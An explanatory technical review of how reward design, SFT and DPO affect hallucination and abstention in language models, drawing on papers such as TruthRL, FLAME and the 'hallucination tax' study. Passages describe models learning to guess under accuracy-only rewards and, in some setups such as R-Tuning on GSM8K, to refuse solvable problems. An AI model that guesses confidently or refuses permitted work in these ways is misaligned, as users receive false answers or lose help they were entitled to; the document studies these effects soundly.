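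Each team tried only a few weight settings. Li and colleagues tested recall weights of 1/4 and 0 but nothing in between, and the win rate on Factory fell from 65.5% at 1/4 to 22.9% at 0. Their results don't show whether a recall weight of 0.05 would have prevented the drop.

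## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

"I don't know" can earn as much as a correct answer under an all-or-nothing truth reward, but no more than a wrong answer when responses are graded against an answer key. A developer can set the reward for abstaining between these extremes, and that choice determines how confident a model should be before it answers.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs λ points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

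$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda$$

Answering pays when this is above zero:

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct scores higher on average than abstaining.

Other reward terms move the threshold. If a helpfulness term adds a bonus h to every attempt, correct or not, answering pays when

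$$p > \frac{\lambda - h}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1 and h = 0.5, the threshold drops from 50% to 25%. The error penalty is unchanged, but the model now gains by answering questions that it gets wrong almost three times out of four. Restoring the 50% threshold would require raising the penalty to 2. If the bonus is at least as large as the penalty, the model never gains by saying it does not know.

If a reward gives c points for a correct answer, a for abstaining and w for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above (a − w)/(c − w). This threshold can be used to compare training recipes that use different scales.

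GRPO applies the same threshold without measuring confidence directly. If a group of N sampled answers has C correct, W wrong and the rest abstentions, the average reward is (C − λW)/N. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when λW exceeds C. This happens exactly when the fraction of attempted answers that are correct, C/(C + W), is below λ/(1 + λ).

### The case against accuracy-only grading

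In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination survives fine-tuning partly because most tests don't penalize errors. They prove that after pretraining, a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to classify. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

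Fine-tuning could replace these errors with abstentions, but popular benchmarks give developers little reason to do so. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a passable answer with invented details. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

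A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with four frontier models from late 2025. Each model answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this check cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and correct answers from 49% to 42%. If one point is deducted for each error, GPT-5's average score rises from 0.05 to 0.28, even though its accuracy falls. The check also lowered accuracy and raised this score for the other three models.

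Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, by telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A single model could then do best at every threshold. If the penalty is unstated, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the consistency check improved all four models' scores at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. With no penalty, the models used the second answer to help choose a best guess, and accuracy rose slightly.

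The argument is logically sound, but the evidence that grading causes much of today's hallucination is indirect. The experiment shows that accuracy scores would make a useful check look bad, but not that developers leave out such checks for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, even though its accuracy was slightly lower.

Stated penalties also have limits, several of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users rarely say how confident an answer should be, so a model could learn to abstain in exams that mention a penalty and keep guessing elsewhere. The right penalty also depends on how much harm an error would do, and a wrong weight limit for an elevator does more harm than an invented acronym. Hedged and partial answers don't fit a scheme that counts only correct, wrong and abstained. A model may also abstain more under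 a higher penalty but still answer too many questions wrongly. The four frontier models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the consistency check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning with an answer key builds the zero-penalty incentive into training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect on questions that have no answer. They used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

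After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%. The "hallucination tax" is this drop in refusals. Any substantive answer to an unanswerable question counts as a hallucination.

To reverse it, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ordinary problems so that they lacked key information or contradicted themselves, then replaced 10% of the training problems with the rewritten ones. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Each cell in the table shows the result of standard training, followed by the result with the 10% mix. SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

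| Model | UMWP refusals | SelfAware refusals | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

A 1% mix had almost no effect. The smallest model needed a 30% mix before it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions. A 50% mix reduced some models' average accuracy on answerable problems, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

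The reward itself encourages the model to refuse some solvable problems. Suppose a problem is unanswerable with probability q, and the model would solve it with probability s if it is answerable. The expected reward is q for refusing and (1 − q)s for answering, so refusing has the higher expected reward when q/(1 − q) is greater than s. If s is 90%, q must exceed about 47%, but if s is 10%, the threshold falls to about 9%. The training data also encouraged such refusals, because about 13% of o3-mini's rewrites failed a manual check for being properly unanswerable.

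Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The mathematics results support this, since refusals rose sharply while accuracy on solvable problems mostly held up. The SelfAware results are weaker evidence because that test used only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

### TruthRL's three-valued reward

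Most questions that a model gets wrong have an answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) addressed these questions with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be correct. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents.

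The table gives Llama's averages over the four tests. R-Tuning is a form of SFT that uses "I don't know" as the target answer for questions the model cannot answer. The two-valued reward gives −1 to both abstentions and errors.

| Training | No documents: correct | Wrong | Abstained | With documents: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
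| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and eliminated abstention, as the threshold formula predicts. Without documents, it also raised the share of wrong answers above its level before training. Changing only the reward for abstaining cut wrong answers by more than 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 6 points. For Qwen without documents, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers from 61.4% before training to 12.9%, but it also reduced correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

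Larger models had less to gain. Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers with documents fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold. The results on CRAG with documents followed the formula.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
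| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend the neutral reward because it gives the highest truthfulness score, defined as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score weighs errors exactly as the neutral reward does, so the result is weak evidence about which reward suits users with different priorities. If an error subtracts three points, the +0.5 version has the higher average score, 0.03 against −0.02.

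More elaborate rewards mostly did slightly worse. One version gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the average truthfulness score from 25.6 to 23.2, possibly because the list of failed questions went out of date as the model improved. The same addition raised the two-valued reward's score from 4.5 to 11.7. Wei and colleagues also tried three ways of rewarding good reasoning, which scored between 35.6 and 37.0 on CRAG, compared with 37.2 for the simple reward. These differences could be noise, but they give no reason to prefer the more complicated designs.

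The quality of the checker mattered far more. When a rule-based checker replaced the language model that graded answers in training, the model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. String matching can reject a correct answer that is phrased in an unexpected way. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a failed exact match does not prove a hallucination, because the reference list may omit a valid answer. If a checker accepts only 40% of correct answers, even a model that is always correct would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per answer under TruthRL's reward, so it would score higher by always abstaining.

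### Training on short and long answers together

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B on both short questions, which a model either answers or declines, and long-form questions, where an answer can be partly right. A correct short answer earned a reward of 1, a refusal 0.1 and an error 0, with a deduction for unreadable formatting. A quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable.

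This reward sets the threshold at only 10%, yet it removed most of Qwen's wrong answers. On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% of questions to 28.9%, and correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On the much harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Many of the original wrong answers were evidently guesses with little chance of being right, which even a small reward for refusing can discourage.

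MiMo became more cautious before it became more accurate. Its hallucination rate on TriviaQA dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy barely moved. Accuracy rose clearly only after the hallucination rate had levelled off. Stopping such a run early would therefore produce a model that is more cautious but hardly more accurate.

The caution carried over to long answers. On FActScore's biographies, the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of requests, and the share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. That share counts refusals as fully accurate, so they could account for most of the rise. Claim counts are more informative, and they show correct claims per response rising from about 4.8 to 6.1 and unsupported ones falling from about 11.8 to 1.9. For MiMo, however, correct claims fell from about 3.8 to 3.1.

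Wang and colleagues attribute the refusals to the short-answer training. The all-or-nothing reward for long answers may also have encouraged them. A refusal contains no claims that could lack support, so unless the judge treated refusals separately, it could have earned 0.8 even after losing the maximum 0.2 points for thin content.

### Calibration-aware generation

A model that abstains from a whole long answer also withholds the parts it would have got right. Suppose an answer has ten claims, each with an independent 80% chance of being correct. The chance that all ten are correct is 11%, so the model would withhold the answer if it required a 50% chance that the whole answer was correct. If it applied the same threshold to each claim separately, it would keep all ten.

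Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, moves the decision closer to the individual claim. It builds its training examples in three steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning, and the step gets a "reliable" or "unreliable" label according to the share of claims with support.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening content from unreliable steps and adding nothing new.

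SFT on these examples teaches the model to label its reasoning as it goes and to base its final answer on the reliable parts. In a second stage, the model writes its own answers and is trained to match a stronger model's token probabilities on them. In a check of 1,000 examples, GPT-5's rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers stayed within the original material.

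The paper compares the method with training that encourages the model to abstain and with two earlier reinforcement-learning rewards, one based on VeriScore and one on the all-or-nothing contradiction check. The figures are average F1 scores on five sets of long answers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Abstention | 37.9 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
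| VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Binary contradiction reward | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware SFT | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| With the second stage | 66.1 | 70.6 | – | – |

The abstention results show that an all-or-nothing choice between answering and abstaining works badly for long answers, though scoring every abstention as zero makes it look worse than it is.

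In the retest, both earlier rewards raised Llama's score by more than six points but barely changed the scores of the two smaller Qwen models. The Qwen3-8B result conflicts with the original experiment on the binary reward, in which the model's biographies kept nearly all their correct claims and lost about three-quarters of their unsupported ones. Such a change should raise F1 substantially for any choice of K, but in the retest the model's biography score rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. Different training prompts, a different checker or less careful tuning of the two earlier methods could explain the gap.

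The new method's own lead also needs an outside test, because VeriScore supplied both its training labels and its final scores.

### Knowledge or general caution

Replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" teaches a model no new fact, but it still helps users by sparing them the false answer, provided that the model does not withhold correct answers as well. Comparing the correct and wrong answers that abstentions replace shows whether the model recognizes what it knows. If it does, it withholds mostly wrong answers, whereas a model that has only become more cautious withholds correct and wrong answers in proportion to how often it gave each.

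The table gives a rough check based on TruthRL's scores for Llama on CRAG without documents. The second row is a calculation of what the two-valued model would score if 45% of its answers were withheld at random, to match the three-valued model's abstention rate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 43% |
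| The same, 45% withheld at random | 23.5% | 31.5% | 45.0% | 43% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 40% |
| Three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |

The three-valued model's share of correct answers was 4 points lower than the two-valued model's, and its share of wrong answers was 41 points lower. That is far better than declining to answer at random. R-Tuning did no better than random, since the answers it gave were slightly less accurate than the untrained model's 47%.

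The two methods differ even more clearly outside the training domain. On GSM8K, where the original Llama solved 83.0% of problems, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Both methods would have looked successful if judged by hallucination rate alone, because R-Tuning's wrong answers also fell, from 16.3% to 6.4%.

A model that can judge its own confidence should also be able to follow an instruction to answer only when that confidence meets a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less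 than a percentage point, so the models were responding to the format of the instruction and hardly at all to the number. Some models also abstained on questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which a model following the rule should not do if its confidence stays the same.

The models did have usable information about their own accuracy. Moon asked each one whether its answer was correct, converted its response into a probability using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. At a 50% threshold, this method answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, while the models that could reply "I abstain" answered only 7%, with 82% accuracy. The conversion did not always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the method scored worse at a 75% threshold than abstaining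 on everything.

Training a model to follow thresholds proved fragile. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at an unseen threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to over 90%. Training on four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order, but the same instruction still stopped the model from abstaining.

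A model can abstain on the right questions because it has learned which ones are hard for models in general. Moon tested this by training a second copy of OLMo 3 on another model's record of right and wrong answers. The copy was about as good as the original at choosing which questions to answer, so OLMo had apparently learned which questions are generally hard. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own record worked slightly better, which suggests some knowledge specific to that model. TruthRL's experiments lacked this control, so part of its advantage may also come from learning general difficulty.

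*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) offers further evidence that models carry a usable signal of their own. It trained six models of up to 8 billion parameters to abstain when they had assigned low probabilities to their own answers, without using labels that showed which answers were correct. The paper found no detectable difference between this and abstention training that used such labels. But these probabilities, too, may be lower on questions that are hard for most models.

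## How training examples change hallucination rates

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO have no reward term for truth, but their training examples still affect how much weight it gets. SFT lowers −log π(y | x) for every example answer y, whether or not y is true and whether or not the model could have learned it before. If an example states a fact the model never learned, training can lower the loss by storing the fact or by making the model more likely to guess.

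In DPO, the labels set the weight. Suppose the same true and false answers appear in many comparisons, and labellers choose the true one a fraction q of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when training multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

As in RLHF, a small β turns a modest majority in the labels into a large change in the model's odds of giving an answer. With β = 0.1, if 60% of labels favor the true answer, training multiplies its odds by 58. If only 40% favor it, training divides its odds by 58. Nvidia's team attributed the TruthfulQA gain from DPO on HelpSteer2 to labels that favored correct answers.

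### Facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured what happens when SFT examples contain new facts. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions drawn from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. Before training, they put each question to the model with 10 different sets of four worked examples. For each set they took the model's greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at every step, and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

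- HighlyKnown (24% of questions): the greedy answer is always right.
- MaybeKnown (23%): the greedy answer is sometimes right.
- WeaklyKnown (17%): the greedy answer is never right, but some samples are.
- Unknown (36%): no answer is right.

The experiment compared training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, testing the resulting models on separate questions. The models answered every test question, so any drop in accuracy was an equal rise in wrong answers.

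PaLM learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Its accuracy on questions outside the training set usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the new ones. Deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the model had memorized the whole training set, and its accuracy was lower the more Unknown examples the set contained.

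A straight line described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

K and U are the Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. When half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. On seven kinds of question that the training data did not cover, the two coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0, so the harm spread to unrelated questions but was weaker.

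Training only on Unknown examples also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at its peak to 55.8% after 50 passes over the training data. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave higher overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones (43.6% against 40.5%), mainly because the model got better at questions it had previously answered inconsistently.

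Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the Unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". At its peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions, with 61.8% accuracy. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong under the original labels. Accuracy on answered questions was unchanged after 50 passes through the training data.

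### Imitating the labels on unfamiliar examples

The relabelling result fits a broader pattern. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model faced with an unfamiliar question falls back on whatever answer would have fitted its unfamiliar training examples best:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

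Here s_i is the label or reward for example i, 𝓛 is the training loss, and P is a distribution over answers that is the same for every question. For SFT, P_unf is the distribution of answers in the unfamiliar examples.

The team tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were all B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted toward an even spread and the second's toward half B and half C.

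On trivia questions, labelling unfamiliar training examples "I don't know" made the model abstain more as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned at random, abstentions were unrelated to familiarity. Rewards in reinforcement learning had a similar effect. With +2 for a correct answer and −3 for an error, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also earned −3, and abstained if abstaining earned 0. Answering has the higher expected reward when confidence is above zero in the first case and above 60% in the second.

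Reward models fall back on a default for unfamiliar claims in the same way, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model overrates. When a reward model is trained on another system's answers, many true claims in them are unfamiliar to it, so it learns to score unfamiliar claims highly. Kang and colleagues instead train a "conservative" reward model on answers sampled from its own base model. Unfamiliar claims in those answers are mostly false, so the reward model learns to give them low scores.

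The comparison between the two kinds of reward model used biographies and plot summaries. FActScore labelled the training answers, with +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. PPO then trained Llama 2 7B against each reward model. The table gives the average share of true facts.

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
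| PPO, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two PPO models wrote about the same number of true facts, so the conservative one gained by leaving out false ones. When asked about the obscure television show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog, while the conservative version said only that it was a series of short films with puppets. Caution may not explain the whole gain, because the conservative reward model had also trained on answers that resembled the ones it later scored, which would help any reward model.

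### Forgetting or a habit of guessing

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training a model on new facts teaches it to give answers it has no basis for. Kang's experiments support this explanation for questions the model cannot answer. The explanation is weaker for why the model starts to get facts wrong that it used to get right almost every time. Learning new facts might instead overwrite old ones.

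*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) measures unfounded confidence, which test accuracy alone cannot isolate, by testing a model on invented people absent from its training data. If the model's loss on their attributes is higher than that of a model with no knowledge, it is confidently predicting wrong answers.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries a set of made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds were equally new to the model, so a general habit of guessing should have done similar damage with both.

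After training on a million facts with realistic names, accuracy on facts the model had known before fell 39 points from its peak, but with random identifiers the drop was at most 4 points at any scale. With 10,000 facts, the drop was 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 when random characters replaced one part of each name, 3.8 when they replaced two parts, and 2.1 for fully random identifiers.

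Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory that links a vector k for each place to a vector u for its country. Learning new fact j, with answer a_j, changes the score of answer y to an old question h by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \rangle \times \langle k_j,\; k_h \rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and ū_j is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two places look to the model. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan toward Greece too, while learning the same about Loc_fcfb46ee hardly affects Milan.

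The experiment does not fully rule out learned guessing. A model could learn to guess only on strings like Loc_fcfb46ee, and that habit would not show up on real place names. But the internal measurements favor overwriting, because the model's representations of known places drifted by about 11% with realistic names and 5% with identifiers.

Fine-tuning on new facts can also harm performance on tasks with similar wording. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through further pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on reasoning questions about the other 1,000. Performance dropped by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

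Dang and colleagues also found that the overall share of new facts mattered less than whether any one kind of fact was entirely new. For example, if every training question about universities concerned unknown people, even a small number of these questions greatly increased errors. Including some known people made the increase smaller. They attribute the errors to weaker attention to the name in the question, but the evidence for this is mixed. Holding the attention layers' outputs steady reduced errors on a test of real-world facts, even though attention to the names fell further.

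These results are compatible with Kang's. A model forgets facts when training overwrites them, and it imitates its training examples when it has nothing to recall.

### FLAME

High-quality human answers contain many facts that a given model may not know. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects an ordinary training recipe, starting with a small test on biographies. They gave Llama 2 7B access to retrieved documents, which raised its factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the same model, without retrieval, on these more accurate biographies.

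SFT on the retrieval-based biographies gave 35.7% precision, slightly worse than the 37.9% from SFT on the model's own biographies. The gap was much larger with DPO. When the retrieval-based biographies were the chosen answers and the model's own were the rejected ones, precision fell to 23.5%, with an average of 34.9 false facts per biography. When both answers came from the model and FActScore picked the better one, precision was 41.6%, with an average of 20.7 false facts. Training on the retrieval-based biographies therefore produced a less accurate model, even though they were more accurate than the model's own. Unfamiliar facts are a likely reason, though DPO could also have picked up other differences between the two sources.

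The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. FLAME first has the model separate instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the first group, SFT uses answers that the pretrained model wrote when given five examples. For the second, it keeps the human answers.

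FLAME's DPO stage uses two kinds of preference pairs. In the standard pairs, the model ranks its own answers by how well they follow the instruction. For fact-seeking instructions, FLAME adds pairs that rank answers by the share of their facts that retrieved documents support. It drops any of these added pairs whose instruction-following scores differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

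The win rates in the table show how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to general instructions over those of the model trained with human-written SFT answers and standard DPO pairs. Alpaca Fact and FAVA are sets of fact-seeking questions.

| Training | Win rate | Biographies: precision | True / false facts per biography | Alpaca Fact: precision | FAVA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6% | 54.4% |
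| then standard DPO | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| then DPO on factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| then DPO on both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| FLAME's SFT | 29.1% | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| then DPO on both (full FLAME) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7% | 58.9% |

After standard DPO, the judge preferred the model's answers far more often, but each biography contained about eight more false facts. Answers to general instructions also became 64% longer, which fits the team's view that the usual reward favors long, detailed answers. Precision fell in some cases but rose by three points on Alpaca Fact, where true facts increased faster than false ones.

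Full FLAME beat the standard recipe by 5.6 points of precision on biographies, 7.1 on Alpaca Fact and 6.0 on FAVA, with no loss in win rate. It did not recover all the precision lost in fine-tuning. The pretrained model, prompted with five example biographies, had reached 53.1% on biographies, although it wrote fewer true facts. Most of these differences would not have shown up on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, where every model scored between 29.9% and 32.2% on the MC1 measure.

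Sorting the instructions mainly protected helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues skipped this step in SFT, the win rate against the human-answer SFT model dropped from 51.2% to 47.6%, and factual precision on biographies fell by a point. When they skipped it in DPO, applying the factuality pairs to every prompt, the win rate dropped from 51.7% to 46.8%, but precision rose by almost two points.

The team also chose factuality pairs by a weighted sum that gave instruction-following (scored from 1 to 5) a weight of 1 and factuality (scored from 0 to 1) a weight of 5. The resulting model had 45.1% precision and a 50.1% win rate, almost the same as with separate pairs. Choosing training pairs by a weighted sum is evidently one way to apply numerical weights in DPO.

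### Ranking answers by factuality

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had already shown how much DPO can reduce hallucination when preference pairs are ranked only by truthfulness. They sampled several answers to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, scored each answer, and marked the higher-scoring one in every pair as preferred. One version scored answers by the share of their claims that Wikipedia supported.

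The other version needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. This rewards claims on which the model's answers are consistent, and such claims are more often true.

The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer for Llama 2.

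| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat (Meta's RLHF model) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, consistency scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on Wikipedia scores reduced incorrect facts by 61% in biographies and 49% in medical answers compared with SFT. Correct facts increased, so the model was not just writing less. The share of facts that were wrong was 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers. Training on consistency scores removed nearly as many errors from biographies but slightly reduced the number of correct facts.

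Human checkers confirmed that accuracy rose. They judged 84.6% of the facts in Llama 1's biographies correct after DPO with Wikipedia scores, up from 58.2% after SFT. Tian and colleagues noticed that the prose got slightly worse, with simpler sentences and biographies that jumped around in time. GPT-4 rated most of the sampled answers less conversational than before. The preference pairs didn't reward coherence or helpfulness, and the tests covered only 59 people and 50 medical conditions.

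DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so unlike online factuality rewards, it cannot penalize new errors that appear as the model changes. But it needs the fact-checker only once, before training begins.

### Flipped labels and a margin

Many preference datasets already exist, and some of their labels favor the false answer. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, keep such data but correct it. In their method, F-DPO, GPT-4o-mini marks each answer as factual or hallucinated. If people preferred a hallucinated answer to a factual one, F-DPO swaps the two labels. It then minimizes

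$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m - \lambda\,\Delta h\,]\big), \qquad m = s(y_c) - s(y_r)$$

As before, s(y) is how much training has raised the log-probability of answer y. Δh is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 if the two answers have the same label. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs.

Suppose a labeller preferred a confident paragraph naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the plain answer "Canberra". F-DPO makes "Canberra" the chosen answer, and Δh is 1. The table shows the loss on this pair with β = 0.1, at the start of training (m = 0) and after the model has moved some way toward "Canberra" (m = 20). "Pull" is the gradient's size as a share of its maximum, σ(−β[m − λ]).

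| λ | Loss at m = 0 | Pull at m = 0 | Loss at m = 20 | Pull at m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.13 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.31 | 73% | 0.31 | 27% |
| 50 | 5.01 | 99% | 3.05 | 95% |
| 100 | 10.00 | 100% | 8.00 | 100% |

Raising λ makes the loss much larger, but it can at most double the initial gradient. Its main effect is to keep the gradient from fading as the model learns. Under ordinary DPO, a pair largely stops affecting the model once the model favors the right answer by a wide margin. With λ = 100, the gradient falls to half its initial size only when the margin m reaches 100, which is unlikely in real training. Pairs whose answers differ in truth therefore keep their full influence, while other pairs lose theirs.

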